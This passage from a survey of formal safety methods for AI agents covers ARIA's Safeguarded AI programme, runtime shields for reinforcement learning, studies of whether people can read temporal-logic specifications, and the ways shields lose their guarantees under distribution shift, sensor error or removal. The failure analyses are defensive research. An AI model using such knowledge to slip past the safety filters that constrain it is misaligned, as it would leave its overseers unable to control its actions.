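In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan from May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to tools for modelling and proof instead. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,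 and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Its first application is cybersecurity. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. This choice avoids much of Dickson's objection, because software is itself a symbol system and a proof about it needs fewer assumptions about physics. It also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter. The current programme still lists the harder physical applications, but it is due to end in 2027.

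*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that current methods for verifying agents as they learn need an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. It proposes that agents learn world models that software can verify, together with an estimate of where each model is reliable. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that is safe according to its model, but the robot has hardly ever been there and forklifts use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

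When conditions change, a language model would rewrite the specification and a verifier would check it for rules that contradict each other. The verifier would not catch a harm that the language model left out. Ammann expects people to keep doing this part of the work. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and part of the programme's funding goes to tools that help people write and audit these.

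## Do logical constraints make an agent's behaviour easier to understand?

People can audit a specification only if they can tell what it permits. Researchers often cite readability as a reason for using logic, because every symbol in a formula has a fixed meaning, unlike a weight in a neural network. But saying that logic makes an agent "interpretable" can mean that people can read the rule, that someone can explain why the shield blocked an action, or that people can read the policy itself. A shield offers at most the first two, since it leaves the policy network as opaque as before.

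### Two robots make a hot dog

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that combined readable rules with enforced safety. One robot arm grills a sausage, places it in a bun and adds ketchup, and a second robot serves the hot dog when a customer is present. The recipe is a formula in a version of LTL for finite runs, which the paper calls "very similar to plain English". Other formulas state general knowledge, for example that a gripper cannot be open and closed at once.

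Software turns all this into an automaton, which has 22 states and 43 transitions for the cooking task. The automaton supplies the rewards, and control barrier functions enforce the safety rules. The robots never left the safe region while learning in simulation, but they did leave it when the barrier functions were removed.

The automaton also made training easier to follow. Li and colleagues started the robots at each stage of the recipe and measured how often they completed it. The robots took a long time to learn to turn on the grill because the reward came only once the switch had flipped. These measurements show which stage was hard to learn, but not how the network chooses its movements. Li and colleagues did not verify the learned policy and relied on the barrier functions to keep it safe.

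### Can people tell what a formula permits?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people find temporal logic interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described it as interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

One study tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw maps for a game of capture the flag, in which the opponents never moved, along with rules in signal temporal logic that limited where the blue team could go. In each of 30 cases, the participant judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. The rules were presented as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

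On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

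Participants also tended to make the dangerous error of accepting a flawed specification. They usually recognised a valid one, but were wrong more often than right when the rules permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan.

In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by having people work through examples. Most of the 55 participants were in one of three groups. Two groups had to draw three winning runs that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each run obeyed the rules. The third group answered without having to draw any runs.

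| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew nothing | 62% | 20 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. When a specification was invalid, participants who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to produce winning examples, but were misled by them. One participant described a better approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The algorithm that computes a shield similarly assumes the worst at every step.

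Both studies set a hard task, because participants had to consider every possible run. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), people who already knew some LTL had a less demanding task, translating short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
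| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later course | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out G ("always"). Without G, the valve rule would apply only if the valve opened in the first second of the run. A shield built from that formula would enforce it but put no limit on how fast the valve could switch afterwards. Many readers also thought that "φ until ψ" allows ψ never to happen. They would not notice that "airborne until target" requires the target to be reached.

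Formulas are easier to read when an expert fixes their form in advance. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for searching recordings of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should change or stay the same in between, and the tool translates their choices into temporal logic. Forty people without special training in logic took part in a study of the tool, and the analysis excluded two who had rushed. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose correctly from four options. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

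People can learn to read simple temporal formulas quickly, but they are bad at working out everything a set of rules allows. A model checker does this reliably once someone has written down the property to check. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to find runs that only just satisfy the rules and having a person judge whether those runs are acceptable.

### What can a shield report when it blocks an action?

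MYCIN, a medical advice program from the 1970s, could answer the question "why?" by showing the rules behind its conclusion. A shield can do something similar, because it has a computed reason for every action it blocks. Suppose the nine-level tank is at level 6 with the valve shut, and the agent asks to open it. The shield could report:

- The rule at risk: the water must not rise above level 9.
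- The time of the breach: the water could reach level 8 after one second and level 10 after two, and the valve has to stay open for three.
- The permitted alternative: keep the valve shut.

The backward computation provides all of this. The round in which it marks a state as dangerous also gives the number of steps within which the environment could force a breach. But an explanation that names only one rule can mislead. The water limit and the three-second rule forbid opening the valve at level 6 only in combination, so an operator who read "risk of overflow" might reasonably object that there was plenty of room.

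In practice a shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state and gives no reasons. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider such tables almost as hard to understand as the learned policy. They add explanations at three levels:

1. A decision tree classifies the current state. It is safe if every action stays within the risk limit, critical if only some do, dangerous if none does, and unsafe if the agent has already broken the rule.
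2. For critical and dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits and which features of the state decide this.
3. If the user asks about a blocked action, the software lists the most likely ways in which it could end badly even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. It adds runs to the list until their total probability reaches the risk limit.

In one example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. In the second tree, only braking is safe at distances below 5 metres. The third explanation shows that the car would move to position 5 and would then hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked. In another example, on a slippery grid with a risk limit of 7.5%, the runs listed to explain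 one blocked move had a total probability of 8%.

The table compares the size of the shields with the size of the trees, counted in nodes.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
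| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first-level tree classifies every state exactly as the shield's risk analysis does, so it is not an approximation. It is small partly because a person supplies features such as the distance to the nearest hole in the ice. Any error in the model, such as an overestimate of the tank's inflow, carries over into the explanations. They can show why the shield blocked the agent from opening the valve, but not why the agent tried to open it.

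### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the size of the trees and leave a user study to future work. A small tree is probably easier to follow than a table with 200,000 entries. However, decision trees did not improve participants' accuracy in the capture-the-flag study, though the question they faced was harder.

Studies of other kinds of explanation give mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) showed people how a different sequence of actions would have prevented an agent's failure. Participants rated these explanations higher on every measure than ones that only identified the actions responsible, but the non-experts in the study did not get better at diagnosing or correcting failures. In *RACCER* (2023), people saw examples of what would have made an agent act differently, then predicted its actions with 76% accuracy. That study used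 a grid world chosen for its simple rules.

Amitai and colleagues ran a second study in which 13 graduate students had to find a planted fault. The simulated car drove normally until it was in a certain position relative to another car in lane 2, and then tried to crash. Eight students could search for clips with temporal queries, while five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. The students first guessed the trigger from two videos and then used their tool to check the guess. The average score out of 3 rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with preselected clips. The groups are far too small for firm conclusions, but the students' comments suggest a reason for the difference, as those without queries complained that they could not retrieve the clips that would have refuted their guess.

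Shields could support this kind of questioning because the game is already solved for every state, so an operator could ask about situations that have not yet occurred. Whether this would improve operators' decisions is still an open question. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. An explanation that raises trust in this way could make an operator less careful.

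### Policies written as rules, trees or programs

People can understand why the agent tried to open the valve only if they can read its policy. Researchers either train a readable policy directly or extract one from a neural network.

A first-order logic policy consists of rules about objects and their relations, such as "jump if some enemy is close". The word "some" lets the same rule work with one enemy or ten, and earlier studies found that such policies could transfer to environments with different numbers and types of objects. Another method is to train a neural network, record what it does in many states, and fit a decision tree that imitates it. The tree can then replace the network, though it may not reproduce everything the network does.

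Programmatic policies are short programs written in a purpose-built language. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) produced them for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. It first trained a neural network as a guide, then used a search to generate candidate programs and adjust their constants to imitate the network's actions. The search selected the candidate that drove best and improved it further.

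One program in this language checks whether the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. If so, it aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. It sets the accelerator using a weighted sum of the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change, with weights of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. Anyone who knows the notation can see what the program computes, but they can't tell from the program alone whether the car will get round a particular bend, because that also depends on the bend and on how the car handles.

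Short programs are easier for software to verify, as well as for people to read. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a similar language, and a solver proved a smoothness property of one of its driving programs in 0.49 seconds.

### Do readable policies cope better with new tasks?

In the 2018 experiments, the programs were slower than neural networks on the training tracks, but they finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. Many researchers concluded that programs generalise better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs had succeeded because they drove more slowly, and trained new networks with half the original reward for forward speed.

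| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

Lap times are in minutes and seconds. The percentages include only networks that learned to complete their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Training the cautious networks was therefore unreliable, but those that learned the task usually worked on new tracks too.

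What an agent can observe also affects how well it generalises. In Karel, a set of grid puzzles, agents were trained on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells and then tested on grids of 100 × 100. Networks that saw the whole grid failed almost completely on the large grids, whereas the programs could sense only the cells around the agent. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view and a record of its last action, it solved four of the five large puzzles perfectly, compared with two for the programs. With a local view, an agent can learn a strategy that works in a maze of any size, such as following the right-hand wall.

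Readable programs, in this case small state machines, had a slight advantage over networks in a parking task. The car has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. The networks' success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in testing, and the state machines' rate fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the networks did.

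Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs would show their main advantage in tasks that need a data structure such as a queue. They built a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember the cells it has visited. A language model improved its own code over 21 rounds and wrote a standard search algorithm that solves mazes of any size, while a neural network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. This was a single run, and the search algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so the result is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

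### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can also fail on an easier task if it has learned a shortcut. *HackAtari* (2024) describes shortcut learning as exploiting superficial correlations in the training data. Delfosse and colleagues had found an example in the Atari game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the opponent's position indicates where the ball is. Both symbolic agents and neural networks learned to rely on this cue, and they played worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

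In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning agents rely on shortcuts in 17 Atari games by altering the games' memory. Most of the changes make a game easier or no harder. For example, in Pong the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a motorway, all the cars stop.

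Every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered games overall. SCoBots, which describe the screen as a set of objects and their relations, lost the least, about 20%. One purely neural agent, IMPALA, still scored above human level on average, so an agent can be robust without a readable design. Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and an altered version. These people adapted far better than the agents.

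Importance maps, a common way of explaining neural networks, did not reveal the Pong shortcut. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. In Pong these are the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the game sensibly. Blüml and colleagues argue that one has to change the game to expose the shortcut in a network. In a decision tree, a reader could see a test on the opponent's position without changing the game. But the reader would still have to recognise the test as a problem, and in the original game it is a good way to find the ball.

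## Where do the constraints fail when deployment differs from training?

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions under which engineers built an agent or shield and those in which it is used. Changing a game, for example, can expose a shortcut in an agent's policy. A shift can also make a shield fail, because the shield's proof covers only the environment that its designers described. The consequences depend on which premise of the proof fails.

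| Shift | Premise that fails | Hard guarantee | Limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment does something the model excludes | The model allows everything that can happen | Lost | Lost |
| Known outcomes become more likely | The probabilities are correct | Kept | Lost if the risk rises enough |
| A sensor or vision system makes mistakes | The shield receives correct labels | Lost | Lost |
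| A new object or hazard appears | The labels mark every unsafe state | Lost for that hazard | Lost for that hazard |
| The mission takes longer | The run ends within the planned number of steps | Kept | Lost beyond that number |
| Someone removes the shield | Every action goes through the shield | Lost | Lost |

"Lost" means that the proof no longer applies, not that a violation must follow. Changed probabilities and longer missions do not affect a hard shield's guarantee, because its proof doesn't depend on probabilities or a time limit.

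### A tank under higher pressure

The shield for the nine-level tank permits opening the valve at level 3. The water can then rise to 9 at most before the valve is allowed to close. If the water pressure increases and the level can rise by three a second instead of two, the water can reach levels 6, 9 and 12 in that time, and the tank overflows.

If the water rises from 3 to 6 in one second, the shield gives no warning. Its abstraction contains no such rise, so the game moves to the paradise state, in which the shield permits every action, although the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The first unusual rise can also come too late for any reaction, as when the water goes from 3 to 5 to 7, which matches the model, and then to 10, which overflows the tank.

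An operator might not notice the problem for some time. If rises of 0, 1, 2 and 3 levels are equally likely each second, only 10 of the 64 possible sequences (about 16%) after an opening at level 3 cause an overflow.

Recomputing the shield does not help, because no valid one exists. Opening the valve even at level 1 can raise the water to level 10, so the valve cannot safely open at any level. It also cannot stay shut forever, because the water may keep falling. Every state is dangerous, including those that the old shield classifies as safe. The designer would have to change the system, for example by adding a tenth level or shortening the hold to two seconds.

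Lower pressure does not cause this harm because it only makes the old shield more cautious than necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. A shield that only has to keep the agent out of bad states remains valid as long as its model contains every transition that can occur, even if the model's probabilities are wrong and it includes transitions that never happen.

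If the agent must also reach a target, the model's possible transitions have to match those of the real environment exactly. If the model allows a gate to open but the real gate has rusted shut, the shield would let a drone wait there indefinitely. Carr and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to construct a shield with the same hard guarantees from a less accurate model.

### When only the odds change

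Suppose a drone has a 0.2% risk of crashing at each step, whatever it does, and its mission takes 20 steps. The probability of a crash is

1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

which is within a limit of 5%. If stronger winds double the risk per step to 0.4%, the probability becomes

1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 7.7%

and the mission exceeds the limit. Nothing has happened that the model excludes, since crashes were always possible. The limit allows a risk of up to 0.256% per step, so an increase of less than a third is enough to break it.

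A robust shield, which is designed for the worst probabilities within a range, tolerates some change. But the ranges that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute from data account for sampling error, not for later changes in the environment. More data makes the shield less tolerant of change because it narrows the ranges around the old probabilities. In the drone example, a robust shield for the 5% limit can exist only if its worst-case risk is at most 0.256% per step, so the doubled risk is always outside its range.

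A longer mission has a similar effect. At the original risk of 0.2%, the drone can fly 25 steps within the limit but not 26. For shields that limit the risk of each decision, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound on the risk of the whole run. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most

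1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

provided that the run starts in a safe state and the agent always has a permitted action. With λ = 1%, the bound is 18% for 20 steps and 87% for 200. The number of steps that the shield looks ahead does not appear in the formula. Looking further ahead may make a particular system safer, but it does not improve the general guarantee.

### Errors in the labels

A shield with a perfect model of the tank can still fail if its sensor is wrong. If the sensor shows level 3 when the water is at level 4, the shield permits opening the valve, and the water can reach level 10.

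The designer can allow for sensor errors by permitting an action only if it is safe at every level the reading could mean. If the sensor is off by at most one level, the agent in the nine-level tank always has a permitted action. If it can be off by two, a reading of 2 could mean any level from 1 to 4. A shut valve must open at level 1 but stay shut at level 4, so the shield can permit neither action.

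For rules about sequences, one wrong label can have a delayed effect. Suppose the sensor reports "open" one second before the valve opens. The automaton for the three-second rule then runs a second ahead and allows the valve to close after it has been open for only two seconds. The valve closes too early even if every later reading is correct, because the automaton keeps no record of earlier readings to correct itself with.

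Scarbro and colleagues built a shield that allows for perception errors and tested it on a simulated aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate which of 15 combinations of position and heading the aircraft is in. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors, then replaces this single estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

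Compared with a shield that assumes the network is always right, this one generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far in calculations of runs of up to 30 steps. At 95% coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck without a permitted action and completed more missions than with the other shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer. It also left the taxiway or turned too far less often at these settings, but partly because the calculation ends a run as soon as the aircraft is stuck.

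A 95% coverage rate applies to a single image. If errors are independent, the set has a 79% chance of missing the true state at least once in 30 images, though a miss may not cause an accident. The rate is also an average over all images, so the network could be wrong every time in a position that accounts for 5% of them.

The coverage guarantee holds only for images like those used for calibration, which may not include rain or dusk. The shield itself can also cause a mismatch, because the calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway and a shielded aircraft visits some positions more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a safety proof for the complete system to future work.

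Another approach is to attach a probability to each label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) computes these probabilities from a model of the sensor and from how often each statement is true in the environment. The second input can change even when the sensor does not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obstacles and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the way is clear. On a quiet street, where there is an obstacle ahead 1% of the time, the chance of an obstacle when the detector reports none is 0.1%. On a busier street, where there is an obstacle ahead 20% of the time, the chance is 2.6%. A system that still uses the old figure underestimates the risk by a factor of about 24. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* use probabilities from sensors to reweight the agent's actions, so with the old figure they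 would permit unsafe actions too often on the busier street.

A safety filter can be unreliable even with perfect information. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to check the actions of robot policies. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but in one combination only 63.4% of episodes were safe, up from 40.4%. A physical robot must also estimate where objects are, which adds a source of error.

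### Hazards that the model does not contain

Suppose a builder puts up a crane in cell 6C after the designer has computed the delivery drone's shield. The specification still forbids collisions, but the labelling function does not mark 6C as a collision, so the shield lets the drone fly into the crane and the software records a flight without violations. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, a shield offers no protection against a state wrongly labelled harmless in its model.

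In this case the formula is correct but the map is out of date, unlike cases where the specification has no term for the harm. A drone that labels cells from live distance measurements could avoid the crane without a map update, but its safety would then depend on the sensor, which might miss a thin cable.

New moving hazards are harder to deal with, even when the drone detects them. A shield computed for one hostile drone permits any action that leaves a safe escape from that drone. A second hostile drone could block the escape, so the designer has to compute a new shield for both, and such a shield may not exist.

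### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained with a shield may have learned little about the dangers the shield prevented. In the nine-level tank, an agent whose post-shield always replaced "open" at level 6 may still choose "open" there, and without the shield this could raise the water to level 12.

Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence in two-player Snake. They rewarded an agent for winning, including by cutting off the other snake, which requires risky moves. In some training runs, the agent also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked. They then tested each trained policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

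| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four policies performed about equally well and never lost through a collision. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded did best. Penalties helped during training, but the agents that received them still did worse than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties are hard to learn from because they punish an action that might lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent experiences the collision itself.

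Carr and colleagues obtained a more favourable result, averaged over six simulated grid tasks. They switched off the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
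| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

In Snake, the policies could not learn after the shield was removed, whereas the agents in the grid tasks kept learning and could discover which actions the shield had been blocking. The grid tasks also gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn the tasks, which favored the shielded agents in the comparison. Gradual removal can therefore produce a much safer policy than unshielded training, but the agent has to commit some violations to learn from them, and it is not guaranteed to stop committing them.

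Adding a shield only at deployment does not endanger safety, but it can reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that earlier studies found a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies experience the filter's corrections during training and learn to avoid unnecessary ones. The mismatch did little harm in Snake, where adding a shield to the agent trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913.

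### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

An agent trained only with a limit on its average cost has no shield, so its safety depends on how well the learned policy works under new conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend an insulin dose or a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose, while too little leaves it too high. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, and the agent cannot observe these traits directly.

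The benchmark covers three treatment groups: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each is split into children, adolescents and adults, which makes nine cohorts. For each cohort, Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms for constrained MDPs on a single patient, in one-day episodes. They then tested the policies for seven days on nine new patients, without further training.

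The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points a shield added for the unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
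| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 6.9 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

For CPO, the drop means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. The risk index weighs low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training. Both sets of figures cover seven days, so the drop comes from the change of patients rather than the length of the runs.

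The algorithms in this benchmark had to keep a numerical cost below 100 on average, and the cost reflected how low, how high and how fast-changing the glucose was. None had to obey an LTL formula or used one to block actions, so these results do not show a logical constraint failing. They show that a policy can learn to satisfy a cost limit for one patient without learning to satisfy it for others. Training on a single patient is an especially hard test. An agent trained on many patients might do better on new ones, but the benchmark did not test this.

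### A shield that predicts blood glucose

The shield in the last three columns of the table uses a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose for up to two hours, adjusting its predictions to that patient's recent data. It checks the doses the policy is most likely to choose, combined with every possible meal size. If an action would bring the predicted glucose too close to an unsafe level, the shield makes the policy less likely to choose it. The policy does not need retraining. Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning needs such checks at test time.

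A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse. For type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell by more than five percentage points. The rules withheld insulin when glucose was low or falling, without predicting what would happen next. The predictive shield kept both rates below 5%.

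The predictive shield helped least when the policy was already poor, as with PCPO, because it only adjusts the policy's probabilities. For type 2 patients without a pump, it also made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to emergency meals, which raise glucose suddenly but may be necessary. That is probably part of the explanation, since low-glucose events under TRPO-Lag fell from 20.8% to 14.0%. But the shield also raised high-glucose events from 0.7% to 3.6%.

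Unlike a conventional shield, it never rules an action out completely. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before the policy converts the scores to probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides an action's weight by about 150. If the policy would choose a dangerous dose with probability 0.9, and the alternatives carry no penalty, this lowers the probability to about 0.06. But if the original probability is 0.999, the same penalty lowers it only to 0.87.

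The predictive check is also inactive when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues switched it off in this range because small errors made it repeatedly recommend emergency meals. They rely on the policy there, although low glucose begins at 70. The simulator rejects insulin doses when glucose is below 70, with or without a shield, but still allows them between 70 and 80.

The safety theorem depends on the quality of the predictions. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL over the prediction period. If the shield permits only actions with a predicted minimum of at least 80 mg/dL, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers the prediction period after a single decision, not a whole week, and it does not cover actions that the policy takes despite a penalty.

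The network's average error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main test, well within the 10 mg/dL margin. But on a separate set of unseen test data, it was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and 13 for adults. The average error exceeded the margin in five of the nine cohorts. The theorem is still correct, but for these patients the evidence does not support its assumption with a small α.

The main tests also assumed that patients follow every accepted recommendation. When patients followed only 75% of them, the shield still added 1 to 5 points to time in range. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kwon and colleagues tried several penalties for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range. Real patients will also eventually have unannounced meals and acute stress, either of which, they warn, could invalidate the predictions.

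## Can a shield detect a shift and adapt to it?

Suppose the car from the braking example drives onto a wet road, where its brakes slow it by 3 m/s² instead of 5. At 20 m/s, it must now be 84 metres from the wall to accelerate safely, up from 54. A shield that still uses the old figure lets the car accelerate 55 metres from the wall. The car behaves as the model predicts until it brakes half a second later, when it is moving at 21 m/s about 45 metres from the wall and needs 73.5 metres to stop. Even if the shield notices the weak brakes at once, the car hits the wall at about 13 m/s.

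A shield can avoid this by starting with restrictions suited to the worst conditions the designer considers possible, then relaxing them as measurements come in. This preserves the proof, but the designer has to know the worst case. The shield can also start from normal conditions and tighten its restrictions when something looks wrong. This lets it respond to some shifts that nobody listed, if it detects them in time.

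### Proofs with an unknown quantity

Feng and colleagues start from the worst case. In one of their models, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, then commanding the full braking rate B slows the train by at least

θ_min × B − φ_max

The braking rule uses this figure in place of B. An expert proves the rule once, for all values of the bounds, so only their values change while the train runs.

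Suppose the car's designer knows that the braking rate is never below 3 m/s², so the shield starts by requiring a distance of 84 metres. The car measures its deceleration with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If 100 readings under full braking average 4.65 m/s², the true rate is at least 4.5 m/s² with 99.9% confidence, and the required distance falls to 59 metres. The method requires a proof that each inference is valid. The safety guarantee is then probabilistic, because noise can make the inferred minimum too high.

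Bounds of this kind can only tighten, so they work for a quantity that is unknown but fixed and fail for one that gets worse during the run. If the road turns icy after the shield has adopted a bound of 4.5 m/s², and the true braking rate drops to 3 m/s², the shield still permits acceleration 60 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

Feng and colleagues use local bounds for a quantity that varies along the route. Suppose a slope can reduce a train's braking rate of 5 m/s² by up to 2 m/s², and this loss changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre of track. The train is moving at 20 m/s and has measured a loss of 0.5 m/s² at its current position. Even on the worst possible slope, it would brake at 3 m/s² and stop within 67 metres. The loss can grow to at most 1.17 m/s² over that distance, so the train actually brakes at 3.83 m/s² or more and stops within about 52 metres.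 The measurement becomes less useful as the train moves away from where it was taken, and the designer has to know how quickly the loss can change.

### Inferring hidden parameters

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, simulated robots whose gravity, mass, damping, inertia and friction change from one episode to the next. The robot cannot observe these parameters directly. Its shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum

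b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

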